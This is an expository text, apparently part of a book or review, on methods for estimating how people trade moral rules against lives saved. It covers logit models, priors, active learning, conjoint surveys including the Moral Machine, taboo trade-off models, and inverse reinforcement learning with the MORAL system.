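Maximum likelihood cannot estimate a finite weight for someone who refuses every time. If a respondent refuses at two, five and ten lives, and β(outcome) is fixed at 0.4, the joint probability of the three refusals is about 5% with β(rule) = −2, 86% with −6 and 99.7% with −10. The implied λ rises from 5 to 15 to 25. A lower β(rule) always fits better, so there is no best value. Some programs report an error, while others stop at an arbitrary large number with an enormous standard error, and a designer might mistake that number for a measurement.

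A perfectly consistent respondent causes a milder version of the same problem. If someone refuses at every number up to 5 and accepts at every number from 10 up, doubling both coefficients always improves the fit, so neither has a finite estimate. The answers still show that λ is between 5 and 10, as they would on a price list.

A prior makes the estimate finite. It specifies which weights are plausible before any answers arrive, and in practice it penalizes coefficients far from those values. For a person who always refuses, however, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose two designers both believe that the median person has a λ of 10, with beliefs that are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. One thinks about two thirds of people fall between 3 and 32, and the other thinks about two thirds fall between 1 and 100. If someone firmly refuses to kill one person to save 100, the first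 designer's median estimate of that person's λ is about 140 and the second's is about 260. The refusal showed only that λ is above 100, so the difference comes entirely from the designers' priors. Both designers also assumed that the person has some finite λ, which an absolutist would deny.

Priors are more useful for people whose answers are informative but few. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people each make 20 choices between actions in everyday moral dilemmas. They estimated each person's weights on ten dimensions identified by a language model, such as moral integrity and privacy. After each choice, some participants saw statements of what it seemed to imply about them, which they could remove or correct. The researchers used these corrections to set the centre of a prior for each of these participants. This raised the accuracy of predictions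 about choices left out of the fitting by 4.5 percentage points when participants could keep or remove a statement, and by 2.3 points when they could regrade it.

The gain was largest after the first few choices and shrank as participants made more. Wojtowicz and colleagues later found that the prior they had used during the sessions was too strong, pulling estimates too far towards it, and that a weaker prior predicted better. An investigator who relies on a prior should therefore test its strength on held-out answers and report how much λ changes with the prior.

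### Choosing the next question

More answers reduce the need for a prior, but respondents tire, and many questions reveal almost nothing. Once someone has refused at five lives and accepted at 20, a question about two lives or 100 is nearly useless, while one about 12 will cut the remaining range roughly in half. If λ lies between 0 and 128 and the person never answers by mistake, seven questions that each halve the range will locate it to within one life.

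Active learning applies the same idea to noisy answers and to options with many features. After each answer, a program updates its estimate and selects the most informative pair to show next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of active learning against random questioning. One shows the pair closest to the current boundary between choosing the first option and choosing the second. The other, a Bayesian version, keeps a range of plausible models and shows the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, usually one for which the models predict different choices.

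The researchers tested the methods on simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. The options had 3 to 15 features, each respondent answered up to 50 questions, and the learned weights were checked on 1,000 new comparisons. Both active methods learned faster than random questioning when the simulated preferences were fixed, noise-free and linear. The researchers then ran tests that violated each of these assumptions in turn.

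When preferences changed partway through, the results depended on the number of features and when the change happened. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 further questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had selected questions to suit the old preferences, and the answers from before the change were misleading.

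The effect of noise depended on its source. In one simulation, the respondent's weights were fixed but the final answer contained some error, as when a person with a λ of 5 sometimes answers a close case wrongly. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even when these errors were large. In another simulation, the respondent drew new weights for every question, such as a λ of 3 on one and 8 on the next. Active learning then gave almost no benefit unless the variation was small, because there was no fixed boundary to search for. An investigator who sees only a few inconsistent answers can't easily tell which kind of noise produced them.

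The third problem was a wrong model of how respondents decide. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or used information that the learning program lacked. Active learning kept some advantage when the mismatch was small but lost most or all of it when the mismatch was large, because a program with the wrong model also makes errors in estimating which questions are informative.

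A study of a single rule and a count of lives is the favourable case because it has very few features. The main danger is that respondents are still working out their views during the first questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest counting early answers less if an investigator expects this. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Vossler and colleagues, 2023) tested an algorithm for choosing questions by asking online workers about policies for allocating scarce resources to COVID-19 patients. When the algorithm chose the questions, 21% more users preferred the recommended policy than when the questions were random. The test measured whether people liked the recommended policy, which is easier to achieve than an accurate weight.

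### Weights in a kidney exchange

An early attempt to use elicited weights in a working algorithm concerned kidney exchange, which lets patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie, and the choice between them may then depend on details of the software. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to break these ties.

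The researchers first asked 100 people which patient attributes an allocation policy ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. For attributes to consider, people most often suggested age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Combining these values produced eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 comparisons.

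The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model and set the strength of the most favoured profile, the young, healthy patient who rarely drank, to 1. Changing one attribute at a time reduced the strength to 0.236 for cancer in remission, 0.103 for heavy drinking and 0.070 for being 70. The patient with all three attributes came last, at 0.003. The logarithms of these strengths are scores on the logit scale, so the ratio of two logarithms can be read as an exchange rate, with heavy drinking counting about 1.6 times as much against a patient as cancer in remission.

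Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the strengths as degrees of importance. The top profile is more than four times as strong as the second, so a randomly chosen participant would pick it over the second about 81% of the time. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone thought one patient was slightly more deserving, they would all choose that patient, and the patient's estimated strength would grow without limit. In answers pooled across people, a large coefficient can reflect agreement between people as well as consistency.

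The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then selects, among the solutions that achieve this number, the one whose patients have the highest total strength. The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, but the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as a type O patient or a type AB donor, because the other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm.

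The exact sizes of the weights hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the algorithm produced almost the same matches. This is reassuring when weights only break ties, but it does not carry over to a blended objective, where changing λ from 5 to 50 changes whether the system kills one person to save ten.

The study measures how people weigh features of patients, but not how they weigh breaking a rule, because no option in its questions involved killing, lying or breaking a promise. The researchers also chose not to let the weights affect how many people received a kidney, because they had never asked anyone to compare, for example, two patients of one kind with three of another. Estimating λ requires questions like that, in which the number of people helped varies. The researchers present the work as a proof of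 concept and do not recommend using the weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients, donors and policymakers would have to help set them.

### Thresholds and rules of thumb

A linear model assumes that each extra unit of a feature counts the same, whatever the other features are. People often explain their decisions in ways that don't fit this assumption. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Each participant discussed which features mattered, then chose a patient from each of three pairs and explained why.

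Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many; one said of having one child or two that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and some cared about dependents only if they were young. In hard cases, several people decided by one prominent feature, such as the years of life gained. Others gave each patient points and compared the totals, which is close to what a linear model does.

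Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgments. Flanigan and Si coded the same transcripts and found some sign of indecision in 18. Yet when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, since thresholds and interactions between features violate the models' assumptions. Self-reports are imperfect evidence for this, because people may construct reasons after choosing, and some participants confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend.

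Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules from choices. It first edits each feature with a function learned from the person's answers. The function might be a straight line, a step, or a curve that flattens out, and it may depend on the value of another feature. The model then adds up the edited features and converts the difference between the two options into a probability, as the logit model does. If every editing function is a straight line, the result is ordinary logistic regression. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person in two kidney allocation studies, with 15 and 40 participants, and to simulated people who followed known rules of thumb. The table shows the average share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly:

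| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better, or only slightly better, than logistic regression, but it better described how they decided. For one participant, it showed that the step from no dependents to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression did not capture either pattern, though it predicted this person's choices with 76% accuracy, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

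A misleading weight can still predict choices well. If someone cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, a linear model will estimate a large weight per dependent when the patients in the survey have none or one, and a weight near zero when they have between one and five. Each estimate would predict choices well in its own survey, but the weight would depend on which patients the investigator chose to describe.

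The same can happen with λ. Suppose a respondent counts lives one by one up to ten, treats any larger number as ten, and applies a penalty of 5 for each victim. This person will kill one to save six or more, so a linear model fitted to questions with one victim gives λ = 5 and predicts those answers well. It also predicts that the person would kill three to save 20, since 20 − 15 is positive. But the person would refuse to kill three no matter how many lives it saved, because the lives saved never count for more than 10 and the penalty is 15.

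With enough answers, an investigator can check for this by giving each number of lives its own coefficient instead of assuming a straight line. λ is then the number of lives at which the fitted chance of acceptance crosses 50%. Repeating the exercise with two or three victims shows whether λ grows in proportion to the number of victims. Letting the rule's coefficient vary with the number of lives would also let the model represent a threshold deontologist for whom only consequences count past the threshold.

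## Conjoint designs and mass surveys of moral dilemmas

Estimating a separate coefficient for each number of lives takes more answers than one person will provide. A conjoint design collects them from a large sample and varies several features at once. Each respondent compares two options, such as two rescue plans. A computer randomly chooses how many people each plan saves, whether it kills a bystander, and whether those it saves are young or old. No respondent needs to see every combination. Because the features are chosen at random, plans that kill a bystander are otherwise similar, on average, to plans that don't, so any difference in how often people choose them is due to the killing.

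### Defining the average effect

Most researchers summarise such a survey with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one feature changes from a reference level to another. The other features stay fixed during the change, and the investigator then averages over all the values they take in the survey. For a moral rule:

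AMCE(rule) = average over the other features of [P(chosen | rule broken) − P(chosen | rule kept)]

Each probability is itself an average over respondents and over the randomly drawn opposing options. Take an invented survey in which a plan saves either two or ten people and either does or does not kill a bystander. The table shows how often respondents choose each plan against a random opponent:

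| | Saves 2 | Saves 10 | Effect of saving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills nobody | 50% | 87.5% | +37.5 |
| Kills a bystander | 12.5% | 50% | +37.5 |
| Effect of killing | −37.5 | −37.5 | |

Killing a bystander lowers a plan's chances by 37.5 percentage points in both columns, so its AMCE is −37.5 points. The AMCE of saving ten people instead of two is +37.5 points. If the effect of killing had differed between the columns, its AMCE would have been the average of the two effects, weighted by how often the survey showed each number of lives.

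### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched it in June 2016 as an online "serious game" and let it spread virally (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). Visitors could share a summary of their choices with friends. The site eventually offered ten languages and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million respondents.

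In each dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill one group of one to five characters, or swerve and kill another. A session contains 13 dilemmas. Six factors (species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender) are tested in two dilemmas each, and the remaining dilemma is completely random. In every dilemma, the survey also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing with the signal or against it. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

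| Factor | Group spared more often | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Among the three strongest |
| Number of characters | More over fewer | Among the three strongest |
| Age | Young over elderly | 0.49, among the three strongest |
| Traffic signal | Legal over illegal crossers | Moderate |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Weaker but clear |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Weaker but clear |
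| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Intervention | Those who live if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.49 means a younger group's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an older group's. Since the age dilemmas always compared a younger group with an older one, the younger group survived about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

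Almost half a million users also completed a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues examined six traits, including income, religiosity and politics, and none reversed the direction of any effect. Preferences differed more between countries. People in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group.

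### Rules and lives in the Moral Machine

Two of the nine factors look like moral rules. Swerving kills people who would otherwise have lived, as diverting a trolley does, so a preference for staying on course could reflect the rule against killing. That preference had an effect of only 0.06, meaning users stayed on course in about 53% of dilemmas and swerved in about 47%. The average user apparently sees swerving as little worse than staying. But the survey has no reversed cases, so it cannot separate the rule against killing from a general reluctance to intervene (κ in the earlier notation).

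The size of the groups also limits what the survey can measure. At most, a swerve kills one person to save five, so a user who would swerve only to save ten looks the same as one who would never swerve. To estimate a weight, an investigator would need to select the dilemmas in which staying on course kills the larger group, and measure how the share of users who swerve changes with the size of each group. The headline effect for number also includes dilemmas in which staying on course saves the larger group, where the rule and the outcome favour the same choice. Awad and colleagues made the data public, so others can do this analysis.

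The traffic signal is even less suitable as a measure of λ, because the pedestrian breaks the law, not the car. Users prefer to spare legal crossers, which shows that they give less weight to the lives of people who put themselves in danger by breaking a rule. In the blended objective, this discount on some of the lives belongs in the outcome value. It does not measure how many lives would justify the car running a red light.

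### Why an average effect is not an exchange rate

Dividing one average effect by another can give a misleading λ from a conjoint survey. In the invented survey, eight extra lives raise a plan's chances of being chosen by 37.5 points, or about 4.7 points per life, and killing a bystander lowers them by the same amount, so this method gives λ = 8.

Half of the invented population has λ = 1 and half has λ = 1,000, so nobody has a weight of 8. People answer without error, choosing at random when the plans are identical. Everyone ranks a plan that saves ten and kills nobody first, and a plan that saves two and kills a bystander last. They disagree only about which of the other two plans is better, so each wins half of the comparisons between them. If the plans had saved either two or 52 people, the same population would have produced the same table, and the division would have given λ = 50. The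 calculation returns the difference between the investigator's two choices for the number of lives saved. A single logit model fitted to the pooled answers also gives 8 and 50.

The average effect is also a poor measure of how strongly people hold a view. If everyone had λ = 1, the effects would be −25 points for killing and +50 for the eight extra lives, which implies a λ of 4. The effects would be the same if everyone had λ = 7, because 7 is still less than eight and every respondent would rank the four plans in the same order.

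Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an average effect can even point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters who rank four candidates:

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
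| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But they care more about party, so they also prefer a Republican woman to a Democratic man. The other two prefer any woman to any man. If each voter judges all four pairings of a man with a woman, women win 11 of the 20 contests. The average effect favours women, even though most of the voters prefer men, because the minority's preference is stronger. The Moral Machine's 53–47 split in favour of staying on course could arise in the same way, even if most users slightly prefer to swerve.

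In response, *Using conjoint experiments to analyze election outcomes* defends the AMCE as a measure of how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Real candidates almost never differ in only one respect, so people who study elections need a measure that combines the direction of preferences with their strength. This is a good defence for elections, where votes decide the result. A designer could similarly use the AMCE to predict how often the public would prefer one kind of action to another across a known mix of cases. But setting λ requires the number of lives at which people change their minds, which a vote share doesn't provide.

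The effects measured in the Moral Machine also depend on the mix of cases. In the main data, the age dilemmas always set younger characters against older ones. The researchers later added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that including them with equal weight would halve five of the nine effects. For age, the young have a survival rate of 74.5% in the main data. When both groups are young, one lives and one dies, so the rate is 50%. Averaging the two rates gives about 62% for the young, and the same calculation gives about 38% for the old, so the effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 without anyone changing their opinion. The effects for staying on course and for the traffic signal would rise, presumably because people decide more cases by these features when the characters are alike.

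The completely random dilemmas show how much context matters. In them, a lone girl's chance of survival was only 15 points higher than a lone adult's. This gap is smaller than the 49-point one partly because the comparison is with an adult instead of an elderly person, and partly because the opposing group could contain any number of any characters, so age was often not the main consideration.

A conjoint survey can still measure λ if it varies the number of lives widely enough. In the invented population, the share who accept killing a bystander would stay at 50% for every number between one and 1,000, then jump to 100%. From this flat stretch, the investigator could infer that no one's weight lies in that range and that a single figure would misrepresent both groups. The same split would appear if the survey asked each person several questions and the model let λ vary between people.

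### Who answered, and an option they lacked

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. This correction assumes that a young woman who took part has the same views as a young woman of similar income and education who didn't.

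*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) provides better evidence, from quasi-representative online samples of 1,174 people in the US and 1,178 in the UK. Half of the participants had to choose, for one feature at a time, which group a driverless car should kill. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. This makes it unlikely that the main effects are due to who visited the website, although an online panel can't reach everyone, and results from two wealthy English-speaking countries are weak evidence about the other 231 places in the Moral Machine data.

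The other half of the participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so for every feature except the number of lives. For gender, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save women over men, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. Almost all of those who saved women when forced to choose would therefore probably have preferred a car that ignored gender. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

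In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that two of the three answers contained the word "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They noted that the third could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in another study, with 843 people, by rewording the third option so that the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But for half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than with the original wording. For the traffic signal, the new wording reversed the result, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

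Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common setting for gender, fitness, status, intervention and the choice between pedestrians and passengers. Most users moved away from it for species, number of lives, age and the signal. The sliders often started at positions estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final settings and makes these data less reliable.

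The two teams' results agree on more than their exchange suggests. People do not want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status, even though forced choices show a preference on each. Age remains in dispute, since about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study chose equal treatment, while the slider settings favoured the young. Awad and colleagues note that users who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it when answering. Few seem to have done so, perhaps because nothing on the site suggested it. Equal treatment is also one of the holistic priorities that Flanigan and Si argue comparisons of single cases can miss.

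A blended objective also needs a weight for the rule of equal treatment. Neither team asked how many lives people would give up to preserve it, which Baron and Goodwin did ask with their two cancer tests. A respondent who prefers equal treatment when the groups are the same size might abandon it to save one extra person, or might keep it even if abandoning it would save a hundred more.

### A penalty for the exchange itself

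Some choice models include a moral penalty of the kind a blended objective needs. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, start from a finding in psychology that people object to trading something sacred, such as human life, for something secular, such as money. The objection runs in one direction. Spending money to save lives is admirable, but accepting more deaths to save money is taboo. The researchers add a penalty for making the forbidden exchange at all, however large or small it is. In their model, the score of a proposed policy compared with the present situation is:

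V = Σ β(m) × x(m) + τ × I

Here x(m) is the change in feature m, such as the number of deaths, and β(m) is the weight on that change. The indicator I equals 1 if the policy makes something sacred worse while making something secular better, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient τ should be negative if people are averse to such trades. The sum corresponds to the outcome value in the blended objective, I to the violation, and −τ to λ. However, τ is on the logit scale and needs converting into lives.

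The researchers tested the model on 99 Dutch car commuters, who each voted for or against 16 transport plans. Every plan raised or lowered a yearly car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year. The 16 plans covered all the combinations, and nine of them involved at least one taboo trade. The table gives the estimates from 1,584 votes, with and without the penalty:

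| Coefficient | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rises by €300 | −0.98 | −1.05 |
| Travel time rises by 20 minutes | −0.52 | −0.57 |
| Serious injuries rise by 100 | −1.11 | −1.01 |
| Deaths rise by five | −0.79 | −0.69 |
| Preference for the present situation | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Taboo penalty (τ) | – | −0.44 |

Dividing the penalty by the weight on deaths puts it in the units of λ. Five deaths count for 0.69, so the penalty of 0.44 is equivalent to about 3.2 deaths a year or, by the same method, a tax of about €126 a year. The penalty's standard error is 0.23, so even if the weight on deaths were known exactly, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 6.4 deaths. Chorus and colleagues call the penalty significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, which is reasonable because they predicted its sign, but it is narrowly not significant on a two-tailed test.

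One plan cuts both tax and travel time but increases both injuries and deaths, and these effects almost cancel out (1.05 + 0.57 − 1.01 − 0.69 = −0.08). After subtracting 0.63 for the preference for the present situation, the model would predict 33% support without the taboo penalty. The penalty reduces the prediction to 24%, and 29% of the commuters voted for the plan. Across all nine plans with taboo trades, the model with the penalty missed the actual level of support by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the model without it.

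Leaving out the penalty also distorts the other weights. The estimates imply that avoiding one death a year is worth about €48 in tax to each car owner without the penalty, and about €39 with it. The simpler model has no separate term for people's objection to the exchange, so part of that objection appears as a higher value on life. A designer who took the value of life from that model and then added a penalty for breaking the rule would count some of the objection twice.

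The commuters also differed widely. When Chorus and colleagues let the penalty vary from person to person in a mixed logit model, its average was −0.65 and its standard deviation was 1.53. They assumed a bell-shaped distribution, which extends above zero when it is this wide. That is probably why the model implies that about a third of people are attracted to taboo trades. The model with a varying penalty fitted the votes much better than one with no penalty, which is stronger evidence than the single average that at least some commuters are averse to taboo trades.

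The study provides limited evidence about λ for several reasons. Whether a plan counted as a taboo trade depended entirely on which of its four effects went up and which went down, so the researchers could not vary the violation while keeping the outcome the same. They did not test whether other interactions between the effects would explain the votes equally well. They also did not ask the commuters which features they regarded as sacred, so they may have misclassified some plans, a problem Baron and Goodwin found in the CNI scenarios. Because each effect came in only one size, the data can't show whether the penalty stays fixed when the stakes grow. Chorus and colleagues mention research on organ donation in which a payment made people less willing to donate but a much larger payment made them more willing, so some taboos may have a threshold.

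Chorus, Mouter and colleagues (2019), in slides about this research, suggested using models of moral choice to develop a "human-inspired moral compass for AI". *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) applied a taboo model to health decisions. In one of its experiments, 691 citizens each answered ten questions about raising insurance premiums to pay for a technique that makes more donor organs usable. The sample is much larger than the 99 commuters, and taboos may be stronger on this subject. But the trade is still between lives and money, and it doesn't involve lying, stealing or killing to get a better result.

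To estimate λ for a rule of that kind, a conjoint survey would have to randomise the agent's own violation separately from the outcome. For example, a health agency might persuade people to take a vaccine either with accurate information or by hiding a minor side effect, and the survey would independently draw the number of lives saved from between one and 10,000. The same outcome would then appear with both methods, and the investigator could find how many extra lives each respondent requires before accepting the deception.

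## Inferring weights from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

A health official who hides a vaccine's side effect to raise uptake reveals something about the weight she puts on honesty, without answering a survey. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the objective that best explains behaviour like hers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour instead. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection. A reward function can also score the options at intersections the expert never visited, where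 a copied turn is no help.

### From a record of actions to a weight

IRL describes a situation as a series of states. In each state the person chooses an action, which leads to another state, and the sequence of states and actions forms a trajectory. To recover a moral weight, an investigator gives every action a reward vector, with one component for the task and one for each rule. Suppose a rescue coordinator is evacuating people from a flood and can take private boats without the owners' permission. The task component counts the people each action brings to safety, and the rule component is −1 whenever she takes a boat. A plan's score under the blended objective is the sum of these components along its trajectory, with a weight of 1 on the task and λ on the rule.

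The investigator then looks for the λ that makes her actual plan likely. In maximum-entropy IRL, the version that Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) use in *MORAL*, the likelihood of a plan rises exponentially with its score:

P(plan) = e^(score of the plan) / sum of e^(score) over all available plans

If chance affects what an action leads to, the formula also multiplies in the probability of those events. With only two plans it reduces to the logit model with β set to 1, as in all the examples here. The table shows how likely each of the coordinator's three plans is under different weights:

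| Plan | People saved | Boats taken | λ = 2 | λ = 4.5 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only her own boat | 4 | 0 | 0.5% | 15% | 88% |
| Take one boat | 10 | 1 | 27% | 69% | 12% |
| Take two boats | 13 | 2 | 73% | 15% | 0.1% |

If she takes one boat, the best estimate is λ = 4.5. A program finds this value by raising λ when the model predicts more violations than she committed and lowering it when the model predicts fewer. If she never makes mistakes, λ is at most 6, because she took the first boat to save six extra lives, and at least 3, because she left the second, which would have saved three more.

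### Refusals without an upper bound

Suppose that another coordinator never takes a boat, and that the most she ever gave up by refusing was eight lives. Any λ of 8 or more fits her behaviour, including an infinite one. As with a survey respondent who always refuses, no finite estimate fits best. A survey investigator can ask about larger numbers of lives, but someone who only observes has to wait for a bigger emergency. Even a thousand more refusals at eight lives or fewer would not distinguish a λ of 20 from absolutism.

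We get an upper bound on λ only when someone breaks the rule. If the coordinator later takes a boat to save 20 people, her λ lies between 8 and 20. People may almost never break serious rules, however. If Moore is right that real interrogators almost never face stakes high enough to justify torture, the records of interrogators who respect the threshold will give us almost only lower bounds.

Even the lower bound depends on what the person knew. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) note in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* that demonstrations may not capture the importance of not doing something. A coordinator who leaves a boat at its mooring may be respecting the owner's property, or may not have noticed the boat.

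Demonstrators could make their weights easier to infer by choosing actions that teach them. Classical IRL assumes that the person acts optimally and in isolation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a person and a robot who share the person's reward function, which only the person knows at first. The best strategies in this model include active teaching. In a simulator, a teacher with a λ of 12 could deliberately refuse to break a rule to save 11 lives, then break it to save 13, which would narrow the estimate of λ far more than years of ordinary work.

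### Behaviour that fits several explanations

Bounds result from missing data, but IRL is ambiguous even when data are plentiful. If a person always chooses action a over b and c, any reward function that ranks a highest fits her choices, and those choices don't show how b compares with c. For example, if someone always tells the truth, we can't tell from her choices whether she considers a lie worse than a misleading silence.

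A learned reward can also spread a penalty over several steps without changing any choice. Suppose the true penalty for taking a boat is 5. A reward function that subtracts 2 when the coordinator takes it and another 3 when the operation ends gives each plan the same total as a single penalty of 5. An investigator who estimated λ from the reward at the moment of the theft would get 2, so comparing whole trajectories is safer.

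How far ahead people plan also affects which weights IRL infers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that different combinations of a reward and a way of planning can produce the same behaviour. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future. Kim and colleagues let the planning horizon vary with the situation and tested their model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking in simulated traffic. The share of new actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% in the first task and from 63% to 72% in the second. Neither task involved a moral rule, but assuming the wrong planning horizon could also distort λ. If the coordinator leaves a boat because she doesn't foresee that it would reach ten more people an hour later, standard IRL assigns her a λ of at least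 10, although she never weighed the rule against ten lives.

Behaviour also cannot show the separate weights of two features that always occur together. If every theft in the data also injures the owner, the behaviour reveals only the sum of the two penalties. A total of 6 could be 5 for theft and 1 for injury, or 1 for theft and 5 for injury. A system that could save three people by a theft that injures nobody would refuse under the first split and steal under the second. Separating the penalties requires observing people in situations where one feature occurs without the other. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this approach to altruism by placing agents in different groups, which lets them separate what an agent wants for itself from the weight it puts on others' welfare.

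Finally, a lapse can look like a low weight. Suppose a man has eight chances to break a rule, for gains of one to eight lives. He refuses all except the one worth two lives, when he forgets the rule. If we assume he never makes mistakes, no λ fits, because the violation requires a λ of 2 or less and the refusal at eight lives requires 8 or more. The maximum-entropy model treats the violation as an error in comparing the options and estimates λ at about 8. Without the lapse, the estimate would have had no upper limit. But if the investigator assumes that the man acts at random on 5% of occasions, the estimate again has no upper limit, because a random slip explains the violation better than any finite weight does. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the man's own account, to choose between these models.

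### MORAL

One response to these ambiguities is to combine demonstrations with questions, as Peschl and colleagues did in an early system called MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning). It first runs IRL on each set of demonstrations to learn a separate reward for each. It then asks for comparisons between pairs of trajectories and uses the answers to learn how to weight those rewards. At the start, every set of non-negative weights within a fixed range is equally plausible. After each answer, the program multiplies the plausibility of each set w by the Bradley-Terry probability that it gives to that answer:

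p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × p(answer 1 | w) × p(answer 2 | w) × …

The agent trains on the average of the weights that remain plausible, and the program picks each new pair by active learning.

The researchers tested MORAL in *Emergency*, a simulated room on a six-by-six grid, with a fire extinguisher in one corner and six lost people. The agent had 75 time steps, and its task reward depended only on how many it spent at the extinguisher. The researchers therefore used IRL on 50 synthetic demonstrations to learn a reward for helping the people. After 25 queries, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. With an existing method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone, the agent saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there, even after 1,000 queries.

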